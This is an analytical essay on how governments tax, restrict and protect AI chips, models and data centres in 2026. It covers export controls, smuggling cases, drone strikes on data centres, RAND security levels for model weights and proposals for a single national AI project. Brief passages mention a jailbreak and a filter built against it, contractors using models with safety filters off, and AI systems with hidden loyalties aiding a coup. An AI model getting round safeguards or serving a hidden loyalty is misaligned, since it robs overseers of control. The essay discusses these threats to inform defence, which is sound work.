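On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but let foreigners use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's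 commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The US order in June stopped foreigners from using models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control. China's draft would instead let foreigners use a restricted model but limit where companies can run it. Limiting the location is closer to a defence against theft, because another country's police and spies could reach weights on a server abroad.

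China's proposal is also easier to plan for. It names categories of technology in advance and applies to any company that exports them, whereas Anthropic learned of its restriction from a letter on a Friday evening. This predictability doesn't make the Chinese government's control less predatory. Chinese companies have much less chance of defeating their government in court, and their customers can't vote the government out. Developers can escape part of the control by publishing their weights, as Moonshot does, but only while the government licenses such releases on easy terms.

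### Whether coercion ruins what it seizes

Jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, argues that a government would destroy most of what makes a laboratory valuable if it took whatever it liked, even if it can control the laboratory this easily. The argument is a thought experiment about the February dispute.

The government first demands an existing model on its own terms and gets it. Within a few months that model is no longer the best, so the government demands the newest one. The new model refuses some military requests because training built the refusals into its weights. The government then orders the company to train a version without them. The damage begins when the company gives in after a legal fight.

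Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. A few senior researchers leave, most likely those who work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, because they are already rich, feel strongly about their work and can easily find other jobs. Each departure forces a reorganization that slows the remaining teams. Investors see a risk that the government will seize the company's secrets, so the company struggles to raise the money it has already committed to spend on compute. The government has to rescue it with loan guarantees and takes board seats in return. By then, customers have moved to better models, and the company the government controls is no longer at the frontier.

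Meta is jhallard's main evidence that money alone cannot rebuild such a team. It hired leading researchers from competitors with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but as of early 2026 it had not caught up with the best laboratories.

Little of this has happened to Anthropic. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, three months after the designation. Its revenue in the third quarter, when the dispute over Fable 5 ended, was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). Growth slowed to 47%, from about 144% in the previous quarter, and the company made an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for compute. In November, Artificial Analysis still ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 above Google's newest model.

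This is only a weak test of the theory, because the government never went as far as jhallard imagined. It did not take a seat on Anthropic's board or make the company's researchers remove a safeguard. The June order did briefly threaten the staff by cutting foreign employees off from the models they were building. Rozenshtein warned that a lasting rule like this would make it very difficult for American laboratories to keep foreign talent. The government dropped the order after 18 days, well before anyone could measure such an effect.

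What the government asked for also matters. In February it wanted Claude to do things that Anthropic's leaders considered unsafe, and the company fought it in court. In June it wanted stronger safeguards, and the staff built a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked more harmless requests. Researchers who care about safety would presumably find the second demand much easier to accept. A government may be able to direct a laboratory without harming it as long as the staff find its demands acceptable. A ruler who controls an ordinary mine or farm has less need to worry about what the workers believe.

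Jhallard expects this protection to weaken as laboratories automate their research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers falls apart if the government pressures it too hard. One that depends on 15 executives and many AI systems would be more like an ordinary defence contractor, which governments know how to manage. A government could therefore wait until the staff mattered less before demanding more. Some forms of control don't require waiting. To take Fable 5 offline, Lutnick needed Anthropic's managers to obey, but he didn't need any researcher to agree.

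## The record of levies and force directed at compute

The US government controlled Anthropic's models in June 2026 without collecting any money from them. It has more chances to collect money from chips, because factories make them in known numbers and ship them across borders, where customs offices can collect on them much as armed groups in Congo collected on sacks of coltan. Since 2025 the government has taken shares in one chipmaker, bargained with two others for part of their sales, and charged a tariff. It has also restricted who may use the chips. In 2026 Iran began destroying the data centers that house them.

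### From a private bargain to a tariff

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, though Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within earlier export limits. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China in return for licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

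The bargain had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control law of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment. The bargain was also worth little, because it depended on China letting its companies buy the H20, and Chinese officials discouraged them from doing so. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, so a 15% share would have come to $7.5 million at most.

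In December Trump offered to allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share, and this time his officials found a legal mechanism for collecting it. On January 14, 2026, he signed a proclamation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the 25% rate applies to a narrow set of chips not intended for use in the United States. Chips for American data centres are exempt, according to KPMG's *United States imposes immediate 25% tariff on certain advanced computing chips* (2026).

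An American import tariff would not normally apply to chips sent from Taiwan to China, but it applies to H200s because they must first pass through the United States for testing. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, third-party testing there was one of the conditions the Commerce Department set when it relaxed its policy on H200 licences a day before the proclamation. The tariff on a $1 billion shipment is $250 million if the chips are going on to Shanghai and zero if they are going to a data centre in Texas.

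TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a Bloomberg report that the 25% tariff on re-exported AI chips was Trump's condition for letting Nvidia sell to China. Critics quoted in World Trade Scanner's *Trump Imposes Narrow 25% Tariff on A.I. Chips Re-Exported to China* (2026) call it a legal workaround for taxing those sales.

A tax set by law has a published rate for everyone it covers, and those who pay it can plan around it or challenge it in court. A payment negotiated with one company depends on what that company stands to lose by refusing. In the model of cereals and tubers, the elite has to set one tax rate for all farmers, but a ruler who bargained with each farmer separately could charge each the most that farmer would accept. The January tariff has a public rate and statutory authority, but in substance it is a bargain. Congress did not vote on it, and the chips that Profit's *Trump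 imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips* (2026) gives as examples come from the same two companies that had agreed to the earlier payment.

The sequence partly resembles a racket as Tilly defines it, since the government imposed a restriction and then charged for relief from it. But the restriction had a plausible security purpose, and the new licences require checks on customers and on remote use of the chips. Charging Nvidia a quarter of the chips' price is harder to defend on security grounds, because a payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip that would help the Chinese military any less dangerous.

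### Shares in Intel

On August 7, 2025, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his business ties to China. Tan visited the White House four days later. On August 22, Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, about 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion.

The government paid for its Intel shares with money it had already promised the company. Of the $8.9 billion, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel had expected to receive this money without giving up any shares. Congress had passed the subsidy as a grant, and the administration changed the terms afterwards. Officials argued, reasonably, that taxpayers should get something for their money, but Intel had already begun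 building factories on the earlier terms, so it could not easily refuse.

The government got less control over Intel than the size of its stake might suggest. It has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can also buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its factory business. That condition discourages Intel from selling its factories, which was the government's main concern. Nobody had threatened to steal the factories, so the stake is better evidence that states want a secure supply of chips than that assets vulnerable to theft attract a protector.

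### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A company that cannot import a chip can rent one in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that this was generally legal until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. Chinese laboratories that rented American chips in Malaysia were mostly avoiding the rules legally, as a company might avoid tax.

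The legality of buying chips through a foreign subsidiary was less clear. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in its last days. According to Quartz (2026), this may have let Chinese companies' branches in places like Malaysia get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. On May 31, 2026, BIS said in guidance that companies headquartered in China had needed licences all along, wherever they operated. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the intervening year, and that data centres could keep using the ones they had.

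The rule in force since November 19, 2026 covers renting as well. BIS presents it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid limits on chip shipments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do.

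An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. About 300 of the chips used in Colossus 2 would be enough, and they fit in four or five racks. A site that small is far too small for satellites to detect reliably, so BIS will have to rely on data centre operators to know who their customers are and who each customer's parent company is.

Operators who already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can make this threat work without seizing anything. An operator who gets no new chips keeps the old ones but soon falls behind, so whoever controls the next delivery has a lot of power.

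The rule counts linked data centres as one, which makes it harder for an operator to split a large contract between neighbouring buildings. Chinese customers could still rent a few racks from each of many unconnected operators. Scattered chips like these are adequate for running a model but much worse for training a large one.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned buyers. A local cloud company in Malaysia now has to apply for permission, while an American competitor there may only have to file a report. Lane would have called this advantage a protection rent, though the stated reason is the risk that chips will end up in China.

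The same document formally deleted the export category for model weights, which the government had already stopped enforcing. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled both chips and weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule's caps on how many chips most countries could import and its ban on storing the most capable private weights in countries such as China and Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security had explained how to count each licensed chip against a country's allowance. By the end of 2026 the government had given up the national allowances and the category for weights, but it was controlling the use of chips, which it could count, more closely than before.

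### What smugglers manage to hide

Smuggling cases show how people hide AI chips, which are supposed to be easy to see. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". Authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people over 400 older A100 chips that went to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

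A larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought $2.5 billion of servers, that many of these went on to China, and that dummy machines took their place during inspections. If this is true, an inspector who visited the site and counted the racks would not have discovered that the servers were missing.

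These people used false labels and false buyers to hide chips in transit, and none of them hid a large working data centre. The quantities are also small compared with the largest sites. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. If all 140,000 had been H100s, they would have matched less than a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2 in November 2026. A laboratory could still train a very good model on that many chips if it had them in one place.

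The estimate's wide range, from 10,000 missing chips to several hundred thousand, suggests that customs services are not counting chips very well. Until someone installs them, chips are more like gold than coltan because they are easy to hide. A company that rents chips can hide its identity instead of the chips.

### Drones over the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI, a British defence think tank, considers it highly likely that Iran targeted the Emirati sites (*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*). According to Chan's *Iran’s revenge* (2026), Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Fortune (2026) describes the strikes as the first known deliberate air attack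 on data centres in a war.

More followed on both sides. The table separates confirmed attacks from claims.

| Date in 2026 | Site | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Amazon, two sites in the Emirates | Direct drone hits | Amazon confirmed the damage |
| March 1 | Amazon, Bahrain | Damage from a nearby strike | Amazon confirmed the damage |
| March 11 | Bank Sepah, Tehran | Missile strike, apparently American or Israeli | Press report |
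| April 1 | Amazon, Bahrain | Strike and fire | Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire |
| April 2 | Oracle, Dubai | Iran announced a strike | Iran's claim only |
| July 21 | Amazon, Bahrain | Missile attack; Iran said it had destroyed the site | Press reports; Amazon declined to comment |
| October | Yandex, Vladimir, Russia | Hit during a drone strike, the third on a Yandex data centre | Trade press |

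The accounts of March 11 and April 1 come from Georgia Tech and News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). The Oracle claim comes from bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports the July attack, and DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* covers the Vladimir attack.

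In September Amazon said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Most customers had already recovered by restoring backups or copying their data to other regions. Customers who had kept data only in Bahrain and had not moved it in time lost it. A developer with copies of its weights on two continents would have kept its model after such an attack, though it would have lost chips.

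Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supports the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The military does use Amazon's cloud, including to run Claude for some intelligence work, but nobody has established that it used these buildings, and RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether it did. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf states and disrupt daily life. The services that failed in March were mostly everyday ones, such as banking, payments and delivery apps. Iran gave another reason for the July attack, retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear plant under construction (W.Media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*).

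There is no public sign that Iran asked any company to pay to be spared. It could not have removed the racks or run the sites, and it did not try. An attacker who only wants to deny an enemy the use of a data centre needs no lorries, electricity supply or skilled staff, and a drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars can disable equipment worth thousands of times as much. Iran also had no future income from Amazon to protect, so it had no reason to show the restraint that Olson expected of a stationary bandit.

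The strikes support one part of the argument about protectors much better than the thefts of model weights do. Amazon can hire guards and build fences against intruders, as Chan points out, but only a government can run air defences. RUSI asks whether governments should require physical protection for foreign companies' data centres and what the companies should owe in return, which is very close to the exchange Olson and Tilly described.

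But owners can also spread their work over several regions, build elsewhere or buy insurance. Goldman reports that the cost of insuring data centres has risen steeply and that some insurers will not take certain risks, so insurance has become less useful.

Working for a government can also put a company in danger. Iran gave Amazon's military contracts as its reason for the attacks, and RUSI explains that military use can make a civilian data centre a lawful target if an attack meets certain other conditions. A company that accepts a government as customer and protector may therefore need more protection than one that stays out of military work. This differs from Tilly's racket because nobody in Washington wanted the attacks, though Amazon still bears the losses.

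Outside war zones, the police are still the obvious protector of data centres. On June 21, 2026, an explosion damaged an electrical substation that supplies a data centre in Mesa, Arizona. *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (Focal News, 2026) reports that prosecutors say a 23-year-old man planted a homemade bomb on a breaker and injured himself. A grand jury indicted him in November. The case shows that an attacker can reach a data centre's power supply without crossing its fence, and that ordinary courts can deal with such an attacker if he lives in the same country.

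### Taxes that a legislature might pass

The January tariff exempts American data centres, and in 2025 more than 30 American states offered them tax breaks. Both policies fit poorly with the idea that visible, immovable wealth attracts heavy taxes. But owners can choose where to build the next data centre, so states have been competing to attract it.

Some economists expect governments to need the money eventually. Today they raise much of their revenue from wages. *Position*, the paper that proposes a token tax, uses a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of national income:

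(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, such as machines and software, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 1 and capital gets 40% of income, a government can raise at most 37.5% of national income by taxing labour. If AI pushes capital's share to 80%, that maximum falls to about 17%. A government in that position would look for something else to tax, whether or not anyone had ever stolen a model.

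Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between taxing the stock of compute, meaning chips and data centres, and taxing the flow of services that people buy from it, and are more sympathetic to the second. *Position* proposes a version of the second tax. At a rate of 10%, a developer that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final consumers, so that it does not pile up as businesses sell to each other. The revenue would go to the country where the customer is, so developers could not escape the tax by assigning their models to a subsidiary in a tax haven, which is the easiest way to avoid tax on an asset that consists of a file.

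Cloud companies would count the tokens. They would first check the reported number from outside, then fall back on an average rate for that type of model, and inspect the system itself only if both methods failed. This puts the collector where every token has to pass, but some of the largest cloud companies also develop models. The paper would apply the same duties to a company that does both, so Google would audit itself.

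The economist Brian Albrecht criticizes taxes on the stock of compute in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). Compute is an input to drug research, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so taxing it raises the cost of all three. He credits Korinek and Lockwood with comparing such a tax to one on steel during the industrial revolution. It is also a tax on capital, and he argues that when capital can move easily, workers pay through lower wages. He thinks a tax on the flow of compute that exempts businesses is just a sales tax and should not be called a compute tax.

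Albrecht also doubts that anyone could define taxable compute, since laptops and phones compute too. Export officials have partly solved this problem by giving each type of chip a performance score. But Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just within an earlier limit, which supports Albrecht's doubt, because a tax with a threshold would encourage chipmakers to do the same.

His June warning that taxed companies would move to Canada or the Gulf did not account for Iran, which had been bombing data centres in the Gulf since March. Attacks on foreign sites make it harder for companies to leave American ones, which raises the amount the US government could charge them.

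Neither kind of tax would bring in much yet. Korinek himself told *The Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax would raise little money. A 10% tax on all of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with no exemption for businesses, would have yielded $1.7 billion. That is less than $7 billion a year, compared with about $5 trillion in annual federal revenue.

Open-weight models also limit how high a token tax can go. A customer who owns a server can run one there, where no cloud company counts the tokens. Suppose a proprietary model is worth $100 a month to him, and an open-weight model is worth $85 after hardware and electricity costs. If the developer charges $10 for the proprietary model, a tax of more than $5 will make him switch. As open-weight models improve, a government can collect less on proprietary ones, however accurately it counts tokens.

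## Security policy: protection from whom, and by whom

In 2026 governments taxed AI chips and took models offline, but developers still mostly guarded their own weights. In the argument that easy theft leads to predatory control, developers eventually fail at this and have to accept a protector. Whether they will fail depends on the thief. A criminal gang is a much weaker opponent than a large intelligence service, and an employee may already be inside the building. Most security plans cover these thieves but contain little about the company's own leaders or its government.

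### A scale of attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and describes the security needed to stop each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it asks for, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as access controls and a second proof of identity at login |
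| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on guarded servers, records of who uses them, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, approval by several people, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, physical limits on how fast data can leave, hardware that shields the weights in use, four layers |
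| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, safeguards like those for top-secret material, eight layers |

In 2024 RAND thought the fifth level was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought the third level would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort. The scale is therefore an informed estimate. If the second group is right, even a government could not keep the weights safe from such an effort.

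RAND's list of attacks includes armed break-ins and a "military takeover", but RAND mostly assumes that a state attacker is a foreign country working in secret. It does warn that companies will find security significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services use force at home. Encryption and guards do little against a government that can send police to the building and order the staff to cooperate.

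### Where the laboratories stand

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a programme to protect its most capable models from most attackers without state backing, including criminals and corporate spies. The programme did not aim to stop state operations that specifically targeted Anthropic, or insiders who could access the systems that process the weights. Anthropic wrote that defending against these threats would take more investment than it had made. The programme therefore seems to fall somewhat short of RAND's third level, which also covers insiders.

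Insiders are a real risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. This access lasted several weeks, until an outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

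Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a more ambitious plan in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first draft from a non-profit task force. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to have the option of reaching the fifth level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. They assume an attacker with roughly 1,000 skilled people, up to $1 billion and several years to spend. Work has to begin early because secure buildings and new chip designs take years.

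The draft is mainly for a laboratory whose models are close to doing all of its research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a laboratory to earn more from using its models internally than from serving customers. This makes strict isolation more practical, since a model that serves no customers can run on a network with no outside connection.

### What security costs

Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its current protections had been feasible at a reasonable cost, but that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It then began testing how stricter security would affect its research. According to *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic postponed the first phase from May to September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements, which it thought would improve safety more. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

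Anthropic (2026) reports that by October it had built prototype environments and run some of its work in them to measure the lost productivity. It gave no figure for the loss. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also set new goals for guarding data centres, because it was building its own. Owning the buildings means fewer outside companies have access to the weights, but Anthropic has to protect the buildings itself.

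Thiergart and colleagues would keep each protected copy of the weights inside a single building and require staff to carry large transfers out on encrypted drives. They note that this might force companies to stop training one model across several distant sites.

How much a limit on the speed of data leaving a building interferes with a model's use depends on what the model is for. At a million bits a second, copying a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about nine months, and by then the model would have lost its lead. A popular service couldn't work within such a limit. At roughly four bytes per token, a service that writes a trillion tokens a day sends out four terabytes of text, which is more data than the model itself contains. If the company split the service among 100 separately limited buildings, a thief in one of them would need 75 days to copy the model, even using that building's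 entire allowance.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, which some considered extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right about different models, because a limit suits an internal research model much better than one with millions of customers.

Even modest security burdens matter when competitors are close. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months and is one month ahead of its nearest rival. If stricter security makes the next model take 20% longer, it arrives 1.2 months late and the company loses its lead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not put the necessary protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that some such promises make sense only if other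 companies match them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) therefore recommends security roughly at RAND's fourth level for all developers whose AI can automate research, without committing Anthropic to reach it alone. The companies could try to agree on a common standard, but each gains if its rivals slow down and it does not. So they may want a government to impose the standard on all of them, even if each could build the defences by itself. Such a rule would not bind foreign competitors, though.

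### Less theft, but more power for whom

Some proposals reduce theft by giving another party control over the model, while others hardly change who controls it. The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Effect on theft | Who gains power over the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger security inside each company | Stops most criminals, but perhaps not the best intelligence services | The company's leaders and security staff |
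| Hardware that never releases the weights | Could stop even the owner of the chips from copying the file, but not distillation | Whoever holds the keys and approves the software |
| Approval by several parties | Stops an insider who acts alone | Every party that can block a decision |
| State custody of the weights | Adds guards and intelligence that companies lack, but also new insiders | The agency that runs the site |
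| A single national project | Leaves fewer places to guard, but makes a richer target | The government, or the people who run the project |
| Public ownership | Has little direct effect unless the models become open | The legislature and public agencies |
| Open release | Removes the reason to steal | Anyone with hardware, especially the owners of large data centres |

Hardware that never releases a model's weights would let people use the model without being able to read the weights file. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked such a tamper-proof module among the field's ten most important projects. Today's commercial chips fall short of this standard, partly because their makers do not design them to withstand physical attack, as Thiergart and colleagues note.

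If such hardware worked, a developer could rent chips from a cloud company, or even from a government, without letting the chips' owner copy its model. For this to work, the developer would have to hold the keys itself and be able to resist an order to hand them over. The hardware would not protect it from an order like that of June 2026, which concerned who could use the models and did not require anyone to copy them.

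Requiring several parties to approve a transfer prevents any one person from moving the weights. Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve requests for access. The choice of approvers matters more when some come from outside the company, because a party that can block a theft can usually block a legitimate transfer too.

Suppose each approver has a 5% chance of helping a thief and a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request, and that they act independently. If two people must both agree, a thief succeeds only 0.25% of the time, but at least one of them wrongly blocks nearly 10% of legitimate requests. If any two of three are enough, both figures are about 0.7%. A two-out-of-three rule protects fairly well against theft without giving anybody a veto. It stops working if one government can pressure all three approvers, so no government should be able to pressure more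 than one of them.

None of these measures protects know-how very well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some research ideas can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Protecting ideas means vetting and watching people. Thiergart and colleagues would also restrict some employees after they leave. Such restrictions might prevent leaks, but they would also make it harder for researchers to quit an employer or government project whose conduct they opposed.

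### The security case for a single project

Aschenbrenner wanted a government project because he expected advanced AI to decide military power and doubted that companies could protect it.

Arithmetic supports the security part of his case. Suppose five American developers have equally good models and a foreign service has a 20% chance of stealing each one. If the chances are independent, the service has a 67% chance of getting at least one. It would have a 20% chance against a single project with the same security. To match that, each of the five developers would have to cut its risk to about 4%. However, the spies who had been divided among five targets would all focus on the single project, so its risk would probably be higher than 20%.

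Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, replied in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that they were not convinced good security required merging the companies, because a government can help several companies protect their weights. Their best guess was that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they were very uncertain.

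A second Forethought work, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), challenges Aschenbrenner's trust that the constitution, the courts and military tradition would restrain such a project. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. AI that did the work of those soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A secret national project would make exclusive access more likely. Davidson and colleagues could still value strong security, because it makes it harder for an insider to plant a hidden loyalty.

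In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang questioned whether a single project would be safe from other states. They argued that rivals would respond if one country pursued dominance through AI, possibly by sabotaging the attempt. A project at a few known sites would be easy to find, and Iran's attacks on Amazon have since shown how cheaply a state can damage a data centre.

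Other proposals accept that companies need government help but not that the government has to run their research. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach the top of RAND's scale. This effort could develop secure hardware and buildings for several companies to use. The experts in *AI Security Priorities* ranked first a government strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Only a state can threaten retaliation, and it can do so without holding any company's weights. But deterrence is less useful against a theft that nobody notices.

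A company's leaders are a danger under either arrangement. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a chief executive from bypassing the rules on employee use. The same reasoning applies to the director of a government project, who would have fewer outside competitors and possibly more secrecy.

### Public ownership and open release

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders support public control for reasons that have little to do with theft. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), they argued that the government should take over the two companies if the companies fail financially. They dispute that profit-seeking firms are the right owners of frontier AI. Under their proposal, research would move to something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress,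 and local or regional utilities could run the computers.

Separating research from compute would spread power more widely than a single secret project, especially if the utilities answered to different governments. Schneier and Sanders also want public models to be open, which would leave less to steal. But they would cut the highest salaries to civil service levels and accept that some researchers would leave, so a public laboratory might struggle to stay at the frontier. Their plan also depends on Congress being willing and able to supervise it. By the end of 2026, the financial failure that would trigger the plan had not happened.

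Open release is the closest equivalent to planting tubers, because it leaves nothing to steal. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for it in 2024 partly on security grounds. Like Aschenbrenner, he thought most technology companies were poorly defended, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that keeping models closed would not stop foreign adversaries from getting them, since those adversaries were good at espionage.

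A developer that publishes its weights gives them to everyone, including the foreign state it feared would steal them, whereas a farmer who grows tubers keeps his food from bandits. Publishing to prevent theft makes sense only if theft is very likely or the model is not especially dangerous. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that people who run a model themselves can keep their data from its developer, but that their misuse is also harder to monitor.

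Governments can still control some models after open release. NTIA expects large or heavily used models to run more often in commercial data centres, where a government can find them. The companies that own those data centres and the governments with authority over them would gain the most power. A person running a model small enough for their own computer would be much harder to control.

### A company moves into a guarded site

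Suppose a developer moves the weights of its newest model to a site that its own government guards and runs. The developer has not released the model and uses it mainly for research. As in the earlier theft example, the model's lead is worth $1 billion a month for six months, and a theft would cut that lead to two months.

Foreign theft is less likely inside the site, because the government can add armed guards, air defences and secret intelligence about the attackers. Suppose the chance of theft falls from 25% to 5%, but the stricter rules slow the company's work and shorten its lead to five months. After allowing for the risk of theft, the lead is worth an average of $5 billion outside the site and $4.85 billion inside. The company would prefer to stay outside, so the government would have to compensate it or compel it to move.

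The effect on insider theft is harder to predict. Background checks and constant supervision make it riskier for the company's employees to steal, but the government's guards, administrators and contractors now have access too. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The company's researchers also still know its ideas.

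The company loses much of its power to refuse. As of February 2026, Anthropic's models for national security work ran on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users needed security clearances, and Anthropic did not monitor what they did, but it still had its own copies of the models. In the guarded site, by contrast, the government controls the building that holds the original weights and can lock out the company's staff by withdrawing their clearances. If the government also has the keys, it can use the model in ways the company forbids and try to remove any refusals built into the weights. The company can then only threaten to stop making new models.

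This is a larger power than the one the US government used in June 2026, when it could stop Anthropic from offering a model but could not run the model itself without the company's cooperation.

The government can also exclude competitors, because it decides who gets a place in the site. If it required this level of protection for all the most capable models, a company without a place could not legally compete. Suppose this lengthened the favoured developer's lead to seven months. Moving in would then be worth $6.75 billion, $1.75 billion more than staying outside under the old rules, and almost none of that gain would come from better protection against thieves. The company might now accept government control eagerly, and the government could charge it up to $1.75 billion for the favour.

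A different design would leave the company with more power. Thiergart and colleagues base their buildings on government standards for secret facilities, but let the company's security chief approve them. A government could share intelligence and defend the outside of such a building without controlling access to the model. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private background checks can be good enough without the government's help. If they can't, the government would have some say over whom the company employs even under this design.

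### Which limits on a protector have historical support

Olson doubted that a ruler would keep promises no court could enforce. A government that guards AI could make its promises more credible by publishing its rules, submitting to courts, competing with other protectors or letting companies leave.

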